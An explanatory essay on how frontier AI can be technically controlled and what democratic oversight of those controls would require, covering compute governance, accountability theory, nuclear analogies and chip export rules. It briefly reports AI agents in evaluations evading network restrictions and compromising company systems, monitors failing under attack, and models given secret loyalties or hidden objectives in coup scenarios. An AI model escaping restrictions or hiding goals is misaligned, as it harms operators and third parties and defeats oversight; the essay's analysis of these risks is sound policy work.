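# Technical Control of Frontier AI and Democratic Oversight

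## What are the control measures, and what would democratic oversight of them require?

Technical control of frontier AI is the use of engineering methods to monitor, limit or stop the most capable AI systems. Governments and companies already use some, such as tests before a model's release and legal duties that begin at a set amount of computing power. Engineers have proposed others, including chips that report their location. Democratic oversight is the ability of voters and their representatives to authorise such methods, see how they work, and change them. A method can work technically even if voters and legislatures have no say in its use.

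### Models, compute and weights

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one in stages. During pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding the outputs they want. They then combine it with other software to make a system that people can use. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, content filters and web access. An AI agent is a system that uses a memory and tools such as a browser to pursue a goal over many steps with little human help.

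Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which universities and small firms mostly cannot afford. Compute governance starts from that fact and uses the supply, location and use of AI chips to observe or steer AI development. But Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when a model is used, which makes the size of the first training run a weaker guide to what a model can do.

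Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A company can keep the weights private and sell access to the model, or it can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Publishing the weights helps researchers and organisations that could never afford to train such a model themselves. It also lets users remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A company that hosts its own model can cut off a customer or fix a fault for everyone at once, which nobody can do with an open-weight model. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones. If that is right, capabilities that companies keep under their own control become available to download fairly soon afterwards.

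### Where the measures act

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, sort technical tools by their target: data, compute, models and algorithms, or deployment. They acknowledge that a company's internal processes could also be a target, but omit them because the difficulties there are mostly not technical. This section includes those processes because they matter to a question about political power. It omits data and separates chips from the training that runs on them, which gives five groups: chips, training, models and algorithms, deployment, and internal processes.

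- Chips and data centres: a hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip or server that reports, limits or proves something about its location or use, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) catalogues 20 hardware-level mechanisms, some deployable now and some speculative.
- Training runs: a threshold is a stated level of compute, capability, revenue or spending above which a duty applies, and the European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP of training compute (a 1 followed by 25 zeros).
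- Finished models: testers measure what a model can do and deliberately try to make it misbehave, a practice known as red-teaming.
- Running systems: the company that operates a system can screen its inputs and outputs, follow the model's written reasoning, restrict its access to the outside world, or shut it down.
- Company decisions: developers adopt safety frameworks that say which capabilities will trigger extra safeguards, and some have promised to admit embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access.

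A single rule can belong to more than one of these groups. The European threshold applies to a training run, for example, but the company must carry out the duties it triggers.

The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with their own frameworks, more than double the number a year earlier. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the frameworks as a mainstream signal of responsible risk management, and notes that California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, requires companies to share their governance and risk-mitigation practices. Even with this disclosure, each company still decides most of what its framework contains and can usually rewrite it.

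Reuel and colleagues are wary of relying on technical fixes for what are often disputes about values, and they list a lack of democratic oversight among the dangers. In their example, a chip-monitoring mechanism that lets a government see the largest private training runs could also be used to spy on individuals who use the same hardware lawfully. The engineering is the same in both cases, so how the mechanism is used depends on who operates it and under what limits.

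### Technical and institutional control

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026 preprint) distinguishes technical control from institutional control. Technical control concerns whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop an AI system. Institutional control concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should do so. Institutional control depends on technical control, since an order to shut down a system has no effect if the system cannot be shut down, but technical control can exist without institutional control.

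Each of the four conditions can fail separately. An engineer may have a working off switch but no permission to use it. A board may have that permission but learn of the problem only after the model has been released. An evaluator may see the problem and have a way to report it to the board, but soften the warning because its next contract depends on the company.

An incident at OpenAI shows that people can have access to information and still take months to understand it. Between May and July 2026, agents in the company's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount in a preprint that engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The staff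 had full access throughout. This is one case at one company, and the preprint does not infer a general rate from it.

Three of the four people who wrote the preprint work on tools for reviewing decisions, which is a reason for some caution about its proposal that laboratories keep decision records. The distinction between the two kinds of control does not depend on that proposal, but it does not fully cover what democratic oversight requires. A security official or a company's safety chief could have the information, authority, independence and time without being elected or answerable to a legislature.

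### Accountability to a forum

*Two Concepts of Accountability*, by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, separates accountability as a virtue, a quality of good conduct, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which somebody can hold an actor to account. In ordinary speech, people often use "accountable" in the first sense, simply as praise. A scrupulous AI company may well have this virtue, but the mechanism requires someone outside the company who can hold it to account.

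Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the institutions of the European Union, defines the mechanism as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum may be a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. The relationship has three stages:

1. Information: the actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum.
2. Debate: the forum can put questions, and can dispute the adequacy of the information or the legitimacy of the conduct.
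3. Judgment: the forum can pass a verdict, and the actor may face consequences.

The consequences can be formal, such as a fine or a veto, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. They need not follow in every case, but they must be possible. For Bovens, this possibility distinguishes accountability from merely providing information.

Transparency alone is therefore not enough. A developer that posts its test results on a website has informed the public, but it has not explained itself to a body that can ask follow-up questions and act on the answers. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue that their own decision records provide answerability at most if the records cannot change anything.

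Bovens describes political accountability in a parliamentary democracy as a chain. Voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate to ministers, who delegate to civil servants and more or less independent agencies. Each then accounts for its use of that power to whoever delegated it, back up to the voters. Delegated authority is power that a legislature gives to an agency or other body and can limit or take back. Bovens wrote about public officials, and his description fits private AI companies imperfectly. Voters never delegated to a company the power to decide when its model is safe enough, so the company doesn't have to account for that decision through this chain unless a statute requires it to. Accountability can also be indirect. Many ombudsmen and audit offices cannot enforce their findings, but they report to a minister or parliament that can apply pressure, and a government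 testing body for AI could work in the same way.

Accountability also serves purposes that can conflict. Bovens lists popular control, preventing abuse, and learning from mistakes. In his assessment, Europe's independent agencies did better at preventing abuse than at popular control, because courts, an ombudsman and an anti-fraud office increasingly monitored them while their connection to elected bodies stayed very indirect. An AI regulator could likewise be honest and well audited but remote from the electorate. Bovens's democratic test is whether an arrangement lets elected bodies monitor and evaluate those who exercise power, and get them to change course.

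### Five questions for every measure

Accountability in this sense mainly concerns past conduct. Legislatures also control conduct in advance by passing laws and setting limits, so a test of democratic oversight has to cover both.

1. Did an elected body authorise it? A statute is the clearest case. An agency rule may qualify if it stays within delegated authority. An order from an elected president has some electoral backing but may have had no vote in the legislature, and a company policy has neither.
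2. Can legislators and the public see how it works and what it finds? The rules of a monitoring scheme and its results are separate things, and a government may publish one while withholding the other. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report can expose a weakness to attackers. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that classification should cover a record's content and never its existence.
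3. Can those affected challenge it? They include a developer under orders to withdraw a model, a customer who loses access, and people whom an approved system harms. A challenge needs somewhere to go, such as a court or an appeals body, and enough information to make the case.
4. Can a legislature change or end it? A parliament can amend its own statute, but no vote can recall an open-weight model after release. In a federation it also matters which legislature is meant, because pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same matter, can take the decision away from a state that has already acted.
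5. Who gains power from it? The obvious candidates are ministers, security agencies, expert evaluators and incumbents, the companies already established at the frontier. The answer may change with time through regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) offers a precedent for putting the same questions to very different arrangements. It compares six, from sentencing software to AI laboratories' voluntary commitments, on questions including whether outsiders can halt the system and whether the people affected can contest decisions. It rates COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, "adequate" for correction because courts and local authorities have restricted or withdrawn such tools. But it gives COMPAS the lower rating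 of "strained" for contestation because defendants cannot inspect the program or dispute its inputs.

Across all six cases, Rost found that public justification and the power to contest were under strain more consistently than the power to correct a system. These are one analyst's ratings, and the sample cannot show whether the cause is growing AI capability or weaker institutions. Still, the COMPAS case shows why the ability to stop a system cannot replace affected people's ability to object to it.

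A measure may still be acceptable if the answer to one of the five questions is "no." Judicial review, for example, limits what elected majorities can do, and Bovens notes that it can look right as a check on power but wrong as popular control. He also warns that too much democratic control can turn agencies into rule-obsessed bureaucracies.

### A monitor that can stop an agent

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to write and test software, and a second program monitors the agent's commands, network traffic and written reasoning. When the agent tries to reach a computer outside its permitted network, the monitor halts it and alerts an engineer. If this works reliably, the company has technical control. However, Bengio and colleagues report that such safeguards, though widely used and often effective, can fail under deliberate attack. They also report that monitoring can become unreliable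 when developers train a system against the monitor's scores.

The company may also have institutional control, if the engineer can keep the agent halted over the objections of a manager with a deadline. But the arrangement can still fail on all five questions. The company installed the monitor on its own initiative, without authorisation from any elected body. The alerts go into internal logs, so legislators may never learn how often the monitor fires or staff override it. An outside business whose servers the agent reached has no forum for disputing the monitor's settings, and may not know the monitor exists. Until a legislature passes a law on the subject, it has no public rule to amend, and the company can loosen or remove the monitor without asking anyone. The company also decides what counts as dangerous behaviour.

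The same software could instead operate under a statute that requires a monitor for agents of this kind, makes the company report serious halts and overrides to an agency, and gives outsiders harmed by an agent a right to complain. The agency could question and fine the company, and would have to answer to a legislative committee for how it used those powers. Most of the answers would improve, even though the monitor's code would be the same. The question of who gains power would stay open, because the agency would gain some, and so would the largest developers if only they could afford to comply.

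## Should decisions about a dangerous technology be left to experts?

A law that gives an expert agency power over AI systems takes some decisions away from company executives, but does not necessarily give voters more say in them. Many people would accept that if the experts made better decisions than the public would. Political theorists call rule by a specially qualified minority "guardianship". The American political scientist Robert Dahl examined the idea in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985) because he thought nuclear weapons were the strongest case for it. He had already written in a 1953 essay, quoted by the arms control blog Arms Control Wonk (2016), that democratic processes did not work effectively for atomic energy policy.

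### The case for guardians

Dahl (1985), in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from the book, traces the argument to Plato's *Republic* and finds versions of it in Confucian thought and in Lenin's doctrine of the party as vanguard. For a dangerous technology, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Some public decisions are extremely complex, and a mistake could kill enormous numbers of people.
2. Making them well takes moral understanding, technical knowledge and the will to pursue the public good.
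3. Most citizens lack the technical knowledge, while a small group of specialists has all three qualities to a satisfactory degree, or could acquire them through training.
4. That group should therefore make the decisions.

Dahl does not dismiss this argument just because dictators have abused it, since that test would also count against democratic ideas. He mainly disputes the third premise.

On moral understanding, Dahl points to the questions that nuclear policy raises, such as whether a state may threaten a massacre to prevent one, which targets it may aim at, and whether surrender could ever be better than continuing a war. Facts matter to the answers. Someone who believes that any use of a nuclear weapon would probably lead to total nuclear war, and that total nuclear war is unjustifiable, has to reject striking first. But that conclusion depends on the moral belief as well as the estimate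 of probability. Dahl sees no reason to think that weapons officials have better moral judgment than other people, and he suspects that their specialisation may even dull it.

Dahl also doubts that experts have enough technical knowledge to justify leaving these decisions to them. Specialists know one subject well, but a policy usually involves several, and their advice often rests on untested assumptions about how the world works. For example, the United States fitted single missiles with several warheads that could strike separate targets. Critics foresaw trouble using common sense. The Soviet Union then built similar missiles, and arms control became harder. By the time Dahl was writing, the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides return to smaller missiles with one warhead each. In another example, the warning centre of the North American air defence command still had no reliable emergency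 power supply in 1982.

Dahl's most original point is about risk. He uses an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme saves 200 of them. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average, and most people chose the first. When the researchers reworded the same options, most people chose the second, and sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones. Dahl then imagines two defence strategies. One has a good chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but if war comes, nearly every American dies. The other is much less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population. Dahl thinks there is no expert answer to the question of which strategy to choose.

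AI safety testing also involves both technical questions and value judgments. An evaluator may be able to estimate how much a model would help someone attack a power grid. But whether that danger outweighs the model's benefits to the engineers who defend the grid, or to other users, is partly a value judgment that skill in testing does not settle.

A defender of expert rule could reply that specialists who are as morally wise as other people, and better informed, should still make better decisions overall. Dahl cites a 1980 review by J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher, who found that expertise brought little advantage in prediction across many fields. That evidence is old and concerns forecasts, so it does little to discredit an evaluator who reports what a model did in a test. Dahl's argument about motives is stronger. Following John Stuart Mill, he holds that people's interests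 are safe only when they can defend those interests themselves. He adds that no regime claiming to rule as guardian has found a satisfactory way to choose its guardians, train them, or remove the bad ones.

But Dahl's historical evidence comes from authoritarian states, which differ greatly from an AI safety agency that a legislature can abolish. His own theory allows for this difference.

### Delegating authority and giving it away

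Citizens can take back authority they delegate, but if they "alienated" it to guardians, they would give it up for good and could recover it only by revolution. Dahl therefore treats abuse of delegated power as a serious problem that every democracy has, but one separate from guardianship.

The line between the two is less clear in practice. *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival But Democracy*, published by Foreign Policy In Focus, quotes a passage from Dahl's book about citizens who know too little to understand the terms on which they could safely delegate their authority. For practical purposes, these citizens have alienated it, even though elections continue. Dahl thought Americans had done this with nuclear weapons by handing the decisions to a small group, and he doubted that they could recapture "a control that in fact we have never had."

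On this test, a legislature can delegate AI safety to an agency without understanding how a neural network works, but it must be able to judge the agency's performance. Legislators can delegate aircraft certification without knowing anything about metal fatigue, because crashes are public and easy to count. Judging performance is much harder when the agency's job is to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened. A year without a catastrophe could mean that the safeguards work, or that they were never tested. If legislators must rely on the agency to tell them which, they can still legally overrule it but have little basis for doing so.

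Nuclear-armed democracies offer some extreme examples of delegation. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), Sterre van Buuren of Sciences Po judges several of them by whether the public can hold the delegate accountable. France appears to have arrangements for passing launch authority in wartime to an unelected official whose name is secret. The secrecy protects the official from attack, but it also prevents anyone from holding that person to account. In Britain, the public knows how the navy selects submarine captains and how it could punish them for disobedience. But the captains carry sealed orders from the prime minister, to be opened after a nuclear attack, and voters do not know what those orders are. Publishing the name of an AI safety official would likewise achieve little if the official's instructions stayed secret.

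### Does the technology itself require central command?

Some arguments for expert control rest on how certain machines work, not on a comparison of experts with voters. They hold that these machines can operate only under centralised command, so a society that wants the machine has to accept the command as well. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the American political theorist Langdon Winner examines this idea. He distinguishes the strong claim that a technology requires a particular arrangement of power from the weaker claim that it is highly compatible with that arrangement. He also asks whether the arrangement stays inside the technical system or spreads to the society around it.

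Winner accepts the strong claim for the atom bomb. He argues that under any political system, a weapon so lethal needs a rigid chain of command, closed to anything that might make its use unpredictable. Democracies therefore have to keep that way of working from spreading to the rest of government. He is less sure about railways, refineries and factories. The historian Alfred Chandler had documented how such systems developed large managerial hierarchies, but Winner does not treat this as proof that they needed them. He worries that talk of practical necessity pushes aside other considerations, such as liberty and equality.

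Winner uses plutonium to show how such an arrangement could spread. If power stations used it widely as fuel, governments would have to guard it against theft by terrorists or criminals. That could justify using background checks, wiretapping and informers on ordinary citizens as well as workers in the industry.

Van Buuren's work suggests that even the bomb requires less centralized control than Winner thought. She separates the limits imposed by the weapon itself from those imposed by a chosen strategy. In every nuclear-armed state with accessible information, the executive controls the launch decision, usually through one person. The common justification, that missiles arrive within minutes, applies only if a state insists on being able to retaliate before the missiles land or its leaders die. Van Buuren cites a 1985 American estimate that, if the Soviet Union attacked Europe, the US government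 could take two or three days to decide whether to launch first, which is long enough to consult some legislators or judges. India's strategy of delayed retaliation could in principle allow wider consultation too.

Other limits on democratic control come from the weapon itself. Nobody can call off a nuclear strike after launch, the war may destroy the institutions that would judge the leaders who began it, and most of the people at risk have no vote in any nuclear-armed state. Van Buuren concludes that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy, but that nuclear policy could still become much more democratic.

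Frontier AI fits Winner's strong claim less well than the bomb does. An open-weight model can run on the computers of thousands of unconnected users with no one in command. The need for guards and restricted access comes from a decision to keep a model's weights away from thieves or hostile states. If the model were dangerous enough, that decision might be hard to avoid, and AI would then be more like plutonium, in that protecting it would lead to surveillance. But a legislature could still decide how much surveillance to allow. It has a reason to decide early because, according to Winner, a society has the most choice when it first adopts a technology and has less as investment and habit build up around it.

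### Speed, secrecy and irreversible harm

Speed, secrecy and irreversible harm are also arguments for controls on AI. An AI agent can do damage before a committee can meet, so someone needs standing authority to act without asking first. That is a good argument for an emergency stop. Legislators can set the conditions for using it beforehand and review each use afterwards, and the operator can usually restart a system after a mistaken halt. It is a weaker argument for letting the same people decide which models to release, since a release can normally wait. Standing powers can also become permanent. Van Buuren compares the power to launch nuclear weapons to an emergency power that never lapses, because a nuclear war could begin at any time. Emergency powers over AI might never lapse for the same reason.

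Some secrecy about a model's weaknesses is reasonable, but nobody can say exactly how much is enough, and officials can use that uncertainty to hide their failures. Even in the United States, which van Buuren calls the most transparent nuclear state, officials denied accidents and greatly understated costs, and nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to declassify. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* links secrecy to the radiological poisoning of thousands of civilians during French tests in Polynesia. Van Buuren thinks governments could limit secrecy about weapons design and vulnerabilities to specific technical details. AI testers could similarly report that a model failed a test, and how badly, while withholding the method.

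The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to act before a disaster, because voting out the people responsible would not bring back the dead. It does not settle how much precaution is right, since people could also die if a model that would have helped doctors is held back. Experts can estimate both risks, but Dahl denied that they have special authority over trade-offs like this one.

A more ambitious argument makes democracy itself the reason for control:

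1. A democratic decision to stop an AI system has an effect only if somebody can carry it out.
2. Without technical controls, nobody could stop a sufficiently capable or widely copied system.
3. A society without such controls would therefore have no choice left to vote on.

The second premise already holds for open-weight models after release, and it may come to hold for others. If it does, the conclusion follows. But the argument shows only that the means of stopping a system should exist. It doesn't justify letting the engineers who build those means, or the officials who operate them, decide when to use them. It also doesn't cover what happens if the people with that power turn it against everyone else.

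### Controls against a seizure of power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that controls on AI can protect democracy from the people in charge of the technology. They reason that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, but that AI systems that surpassed top human experts could replace those people. A small group might then seize and hold power with hardly any human support.

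Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey one person. The leader of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems, which would pass it on to the systems they helped design until it reached military ones. A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

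Many of the proposed remedies are familiar safety controls applied to senior insiders as well as outside criminals. Developers would train systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. They would divide development among separate teams, log the use of powerful models, and give auditors access to the training data. This access seems to matter, since in one experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, teams with the training data discovered a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person could direct enough of it to stage a coup.

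This argument does not assume virtuous guardians, because its controls are meant to work even if the people at the top are untrustworthy. It depends on AI becoming far more capable than it was in April 2025, when the three wrote. They do not estimate how many leaders would attempt a coup, and they concede that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards. They hope that others who benefit from the safeguards would resist their removal, and that some leaders would never attempt a coup without an easy opportunity.

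The argument counts against some controls. Davidson and colleagues warn that executives or officials could demand exclusive access to the best systems on security grounds. Restricting a dangerous model to a few vetted people makes it harder for outsiders to misuse, but gives those few an advantage over everyone else. As a compromise, they propose sharing planning and other general-purpose abilities with the public where that is safe. Where it isn't, they recommend still giving access to many people across the company, its auditors, the executive and the legislature. They also advise governments not to merge AI development into one project unless other risks make it necessary. They note that company policies are easy to adopt and drop, while laws are hard to pass and repeal, which is a reason to involve a legislature before anyone is in a position to attempt a coup.

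### Who decides what counts as safe?

Almost everyone in a democracy would call a coup a harm, but people agree less about much else that is called AI safety. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, called the field's prevailing technical agenda inadequate. They observed that companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems, and they argued for a "sociotechnical" approach. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means studying an AI system's risks as part of the wider social systems around it. For example, a model could pass every test for dangerous knowledge and still do harm through the way a police force uses it.

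This objection applies at an earlier stage than Dahl's. Before experts can weigh the risks, someone has to choose which ones they will measure, and that choice affects which harms decision-makers hear about.

Defenders of wider participation conclude that the public should help make decisions about dangerous technology. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that every technological system is political, and that citizens must keep participating if a system is to be safe for everyone it affects. It proposes channels for dissent before, during and after a decision about values. In *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels*, Zhang, Chandra and colleagues (2024) think democratic processes are especially valuable for decisions that affect society as a whole, and they set out milestones for measuring an organisation's progress. They treat public consultations by Meta and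 Anthropic as promising first steps. People also need to know where their involvement would make a difference. The AI researcher Rishi Bommasani suggested that this requires more transparency about the whole process of developing a model, according to an account by Stanford's Center for Ethics in Society of a workshop that Lazar helped to organise.

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich raises five objections to the call for broader and deeper participation. He argues that the call rests on weak grounds, since it does not answer a real demand for legitimacy. Participation also duplicates existing institutions of government. It uses a lot of resources, which creates injustices of its own. It can be morally short-sighted, because the public may overlook things that matter. And it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt people to demand it. Himmelreich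 is not defending guardianship, but he would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic than ask more people to take part in more decisions.

The objection about resources is strong, because few people have time to deliberate over every setting in every AI product, and those who do are unlikely to be typical. It is weaker against Zhang and colleagues, who value participation most in decisions that affect society broadly. The objection about duplication depends on the case. A public hearing about a hospital's software may repeat a medical regulator's work, but if no law requires a regulator to review a frontier model before release, there is no public decision to duplicate. Himmelreich's own proposal would then require a legislature to create an agency before anyone could make it more democratic.

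### Can communities govern AI without a centre?

Some critics want to go beyond consultation and move authority from companies and regulators to the communities that AI affects. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* attributes this view to groups including the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, and argues that such a transfer cannot work without coordinating institutions. A network of small, community-owned models would still need someone to pay for the computers, set common technical standards and settle disputes over data. Communities would lack the money, skill and legal authority to do these things by voluntary agreement. It is also unclear who belongs to the relevant community, and those who attend meetings tend to be activists, academics and public-participation professionals.

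Cosmos Institute, which funds and trains technologists, proposes that most decisions about AI be made close to the people who use it, rather than all by central government. It draws on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation. In eastern Spain, farmers' associations allocate water along each canal, and a tribunal in Valencia has settled disputes between communities for at least five centuries. Under a similar arrangement for AI, a medical board could refuse to certify practices that rely on unsafe tools, and an insurer could charge more to doctors who ignored professional standards.

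Such bodies would spread power among more institutions, but experts would mostly run them, and professions have interests of their own. A reader's comment below the essay gives the example of taxi drivers, who might call a technology unsafe because it threatened their jobs. The essay also accepts that checks on the use of AI cannot end the concentration of frontier development in a few laboratories. It leaves the security of model weights and the thresholds for certain dangerous capabilities to governments, acting alone or together. Even this decentralised plan therefore relies on central authorities for the most dangerous systems, and voters would still need a way to judge those authorities and take back their power.

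## Why govern AI through computing power, and what does it let governments see and do?

A government can oversee the most powerful AI systems only if it can find them and influence whoever is building them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is a particularly effective place to start. People can easily copy data, algorithms and trained models, but a chip is a physical object that only one company can use at a time. The paper's 19 authors include academics and several employees of OpenAI, whose training runs would fall under rules on compute. They disagree considerably about which of the policies they describe are desirable.

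### Four properties of compute

Compute is detectable because the chips for training a frontier model fill a large data centre. The building can cover several football fields, and it needs permits, cooling and as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023. An operator might hide a data centre underground, although nobody had yet shown that this would work for an AI supercomputer. Satellite images also show little of what happens inside, since most large data centres do a lot of ordinary computing.

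Compute is excludable, meaning whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them. Information is much harder to withhold. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute can also be measured. An inspector can estimate total computing power by counting chips and multiplying by their speed. There is no comparable measure of researchers' talent, and a government that tried to ration talent would soon conflict with freedom of thought and association.

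Finally, a few companies dominate the supply chain. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, only the Dutch firm ASML made the lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactured most of those chips, and the American firm Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing the processors used in AI data centres. A government with influence over one of these companies can affect the supply of advanced chips almost everywhere.

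These properties make it feasible to regulate AI before a model exists. Sastry and colleagues think that regulating only a model's release and use would be too late for the worst risks. A finished model can run on a few computers that no regulator would notice, and thieves could copy it before its developer released it.

The case for governing compute is weaker for small or modified models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed humans with less than a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 Chat model with one chip and $200. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for any given ability each year. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need the most compute, so only a few companies will be able to build them first. That would give a government some warning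 of a dangerous new ability, but would not let it control that ability once models needed little compute to achieve it.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues describe three things that compute can help a government do. One is visibility, the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring companies to report to the government any training runs above a set size, as well as the location and total computing power of their largest groups of chips. Before then, officials usually learned about a new model when its developer announced it.

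Allocating compute lets governments influence which AI systems get built, when and by whom. The National AI Research Resource, an American public programme, gives compute to researchers who could not afford it commercially. Export controls deny chips to a rival country. A more drastic idea is a "compute reserve", in which a government or group of governments buys most or all of the newest chips at market prices and releases them at a chosen pace. In one illustration, the reserve decides that AI is advancing too quickly for society to adapt, so it delivers half of each order and holds the rest for at least another six months.

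The reserve would resemble a central bank, which controls the money supply at some distance from party politics. But how fast AI should advance is partly a question of values, so the experts running the reserve would hold a kind of authority that Dahl thought experts had no special claim to. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that societies rarely give policymakers such sweeping power over a technical field, and leave open whether doing so would be wise.

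Enforcement is the ability to prevent or respond to violations. A cloud provider, which rents out computers over the internet, could refuse to host a large AI system until the customer submitted the results of an audit. It could also cut off a customer that later broke the rules. Sastry and colleagues want regulators to set those conditions, because providers earn money by granting access. They also discuss building restrictions into the chips, though they consider this much more speculative.

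### How a reporting scheme works

Most AI developers rent their chips, and outside China they rent mainly from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. "Know-your-customer" rules, familiar from banking, require a business to find out who its clients are. Suppose that, under a scheme like the one in the 2023 order, a company rents 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days to train a model.

1. Before the run, the provider checks the customer's identity and ownership. The developer separately notifies the government that it plans to train a large model.
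2. During the run, the provider records how many chips the customer uses, of what type, for how long and how they are connected. It needs much of this for the bill, which comes to 24 million chip-hours. On the speed and efficiency figures that Sastry and colleagues use, the run would take about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than their figure for GPT-4. Even at the chips' full quoted speed, the total would stay below the 10^26 in the 2023 order, so the provider could rule out a run of that size.
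3. If the job is large enough, the provider reports it. The 2023 order directed the Commerce Department to set up such a system for foreign customers. The developer also had to give the government the results of its safety tests.
4. The regulator compares the reports. A large job that no developer had declared would be a reason to investigate. If a model later caused harm, the regulator could work with the provider to shut it down and identify who was responsible.

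The provider would still know little about the model. The chips receive very basic instructions, from which it is hard to work out what the customer is making. A provider can often distinguish training from everyday use, because a model in use constantly exchanges internet traffic with its users, while a training run mostly reads data stored nearby. But the provider can't tell from these patterns whether the model is learning to design medicines or toxins. Customers also expect their provider not to read their data or steal their designs. If a developer could split its training among several providers, each would see only part of the job. A company that trains models in its own data centres, as Google and Meta can, has no outside provider to report on it.

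A scheme like this would give new duties to companies that are already powerful. Amazon, Microsoft and Google either build models or partner closely with developers, so they would be collecting information for the regulator about their own competitors. The regulator would then have an unusually complete picture of the industry. Sastry and colleagues warn that spies would want it, and that an official who left for one of the companies could take valuable knowledge with them.

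President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The clearest know-your-customer duties in force in late 2026 come from export law. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that companies supplying advanced chips to a foreign data centre must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese or other restricted companies own or control them. These duties can help the Commerce Department discover that a Chinese company is renting chips in Malaysia, but would not alert it to an American company training a dangerous model in Texas.

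### Chip export controls in late 2026

Export controls are the most developed form of compute governance now in force. In October 2022, the United States banned selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, and it updated the restrictions a year later. By the autumn of 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), suppliers needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another restricted country, wherever that company operated.

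Chinese companies could apparently still rent the chips they were unable to buy. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, a Polish article citing the *Wall Street Journal*, describes how the Shanghai start-up INF Tech gained access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips in Indonesia. The local operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer. At the time, the Commerce Department did not treat cloud services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would have given the department authority over remote access, but the bill did not become law.

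The department acted anyway, and its new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere abroad will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also covers customers that train models for restricted companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

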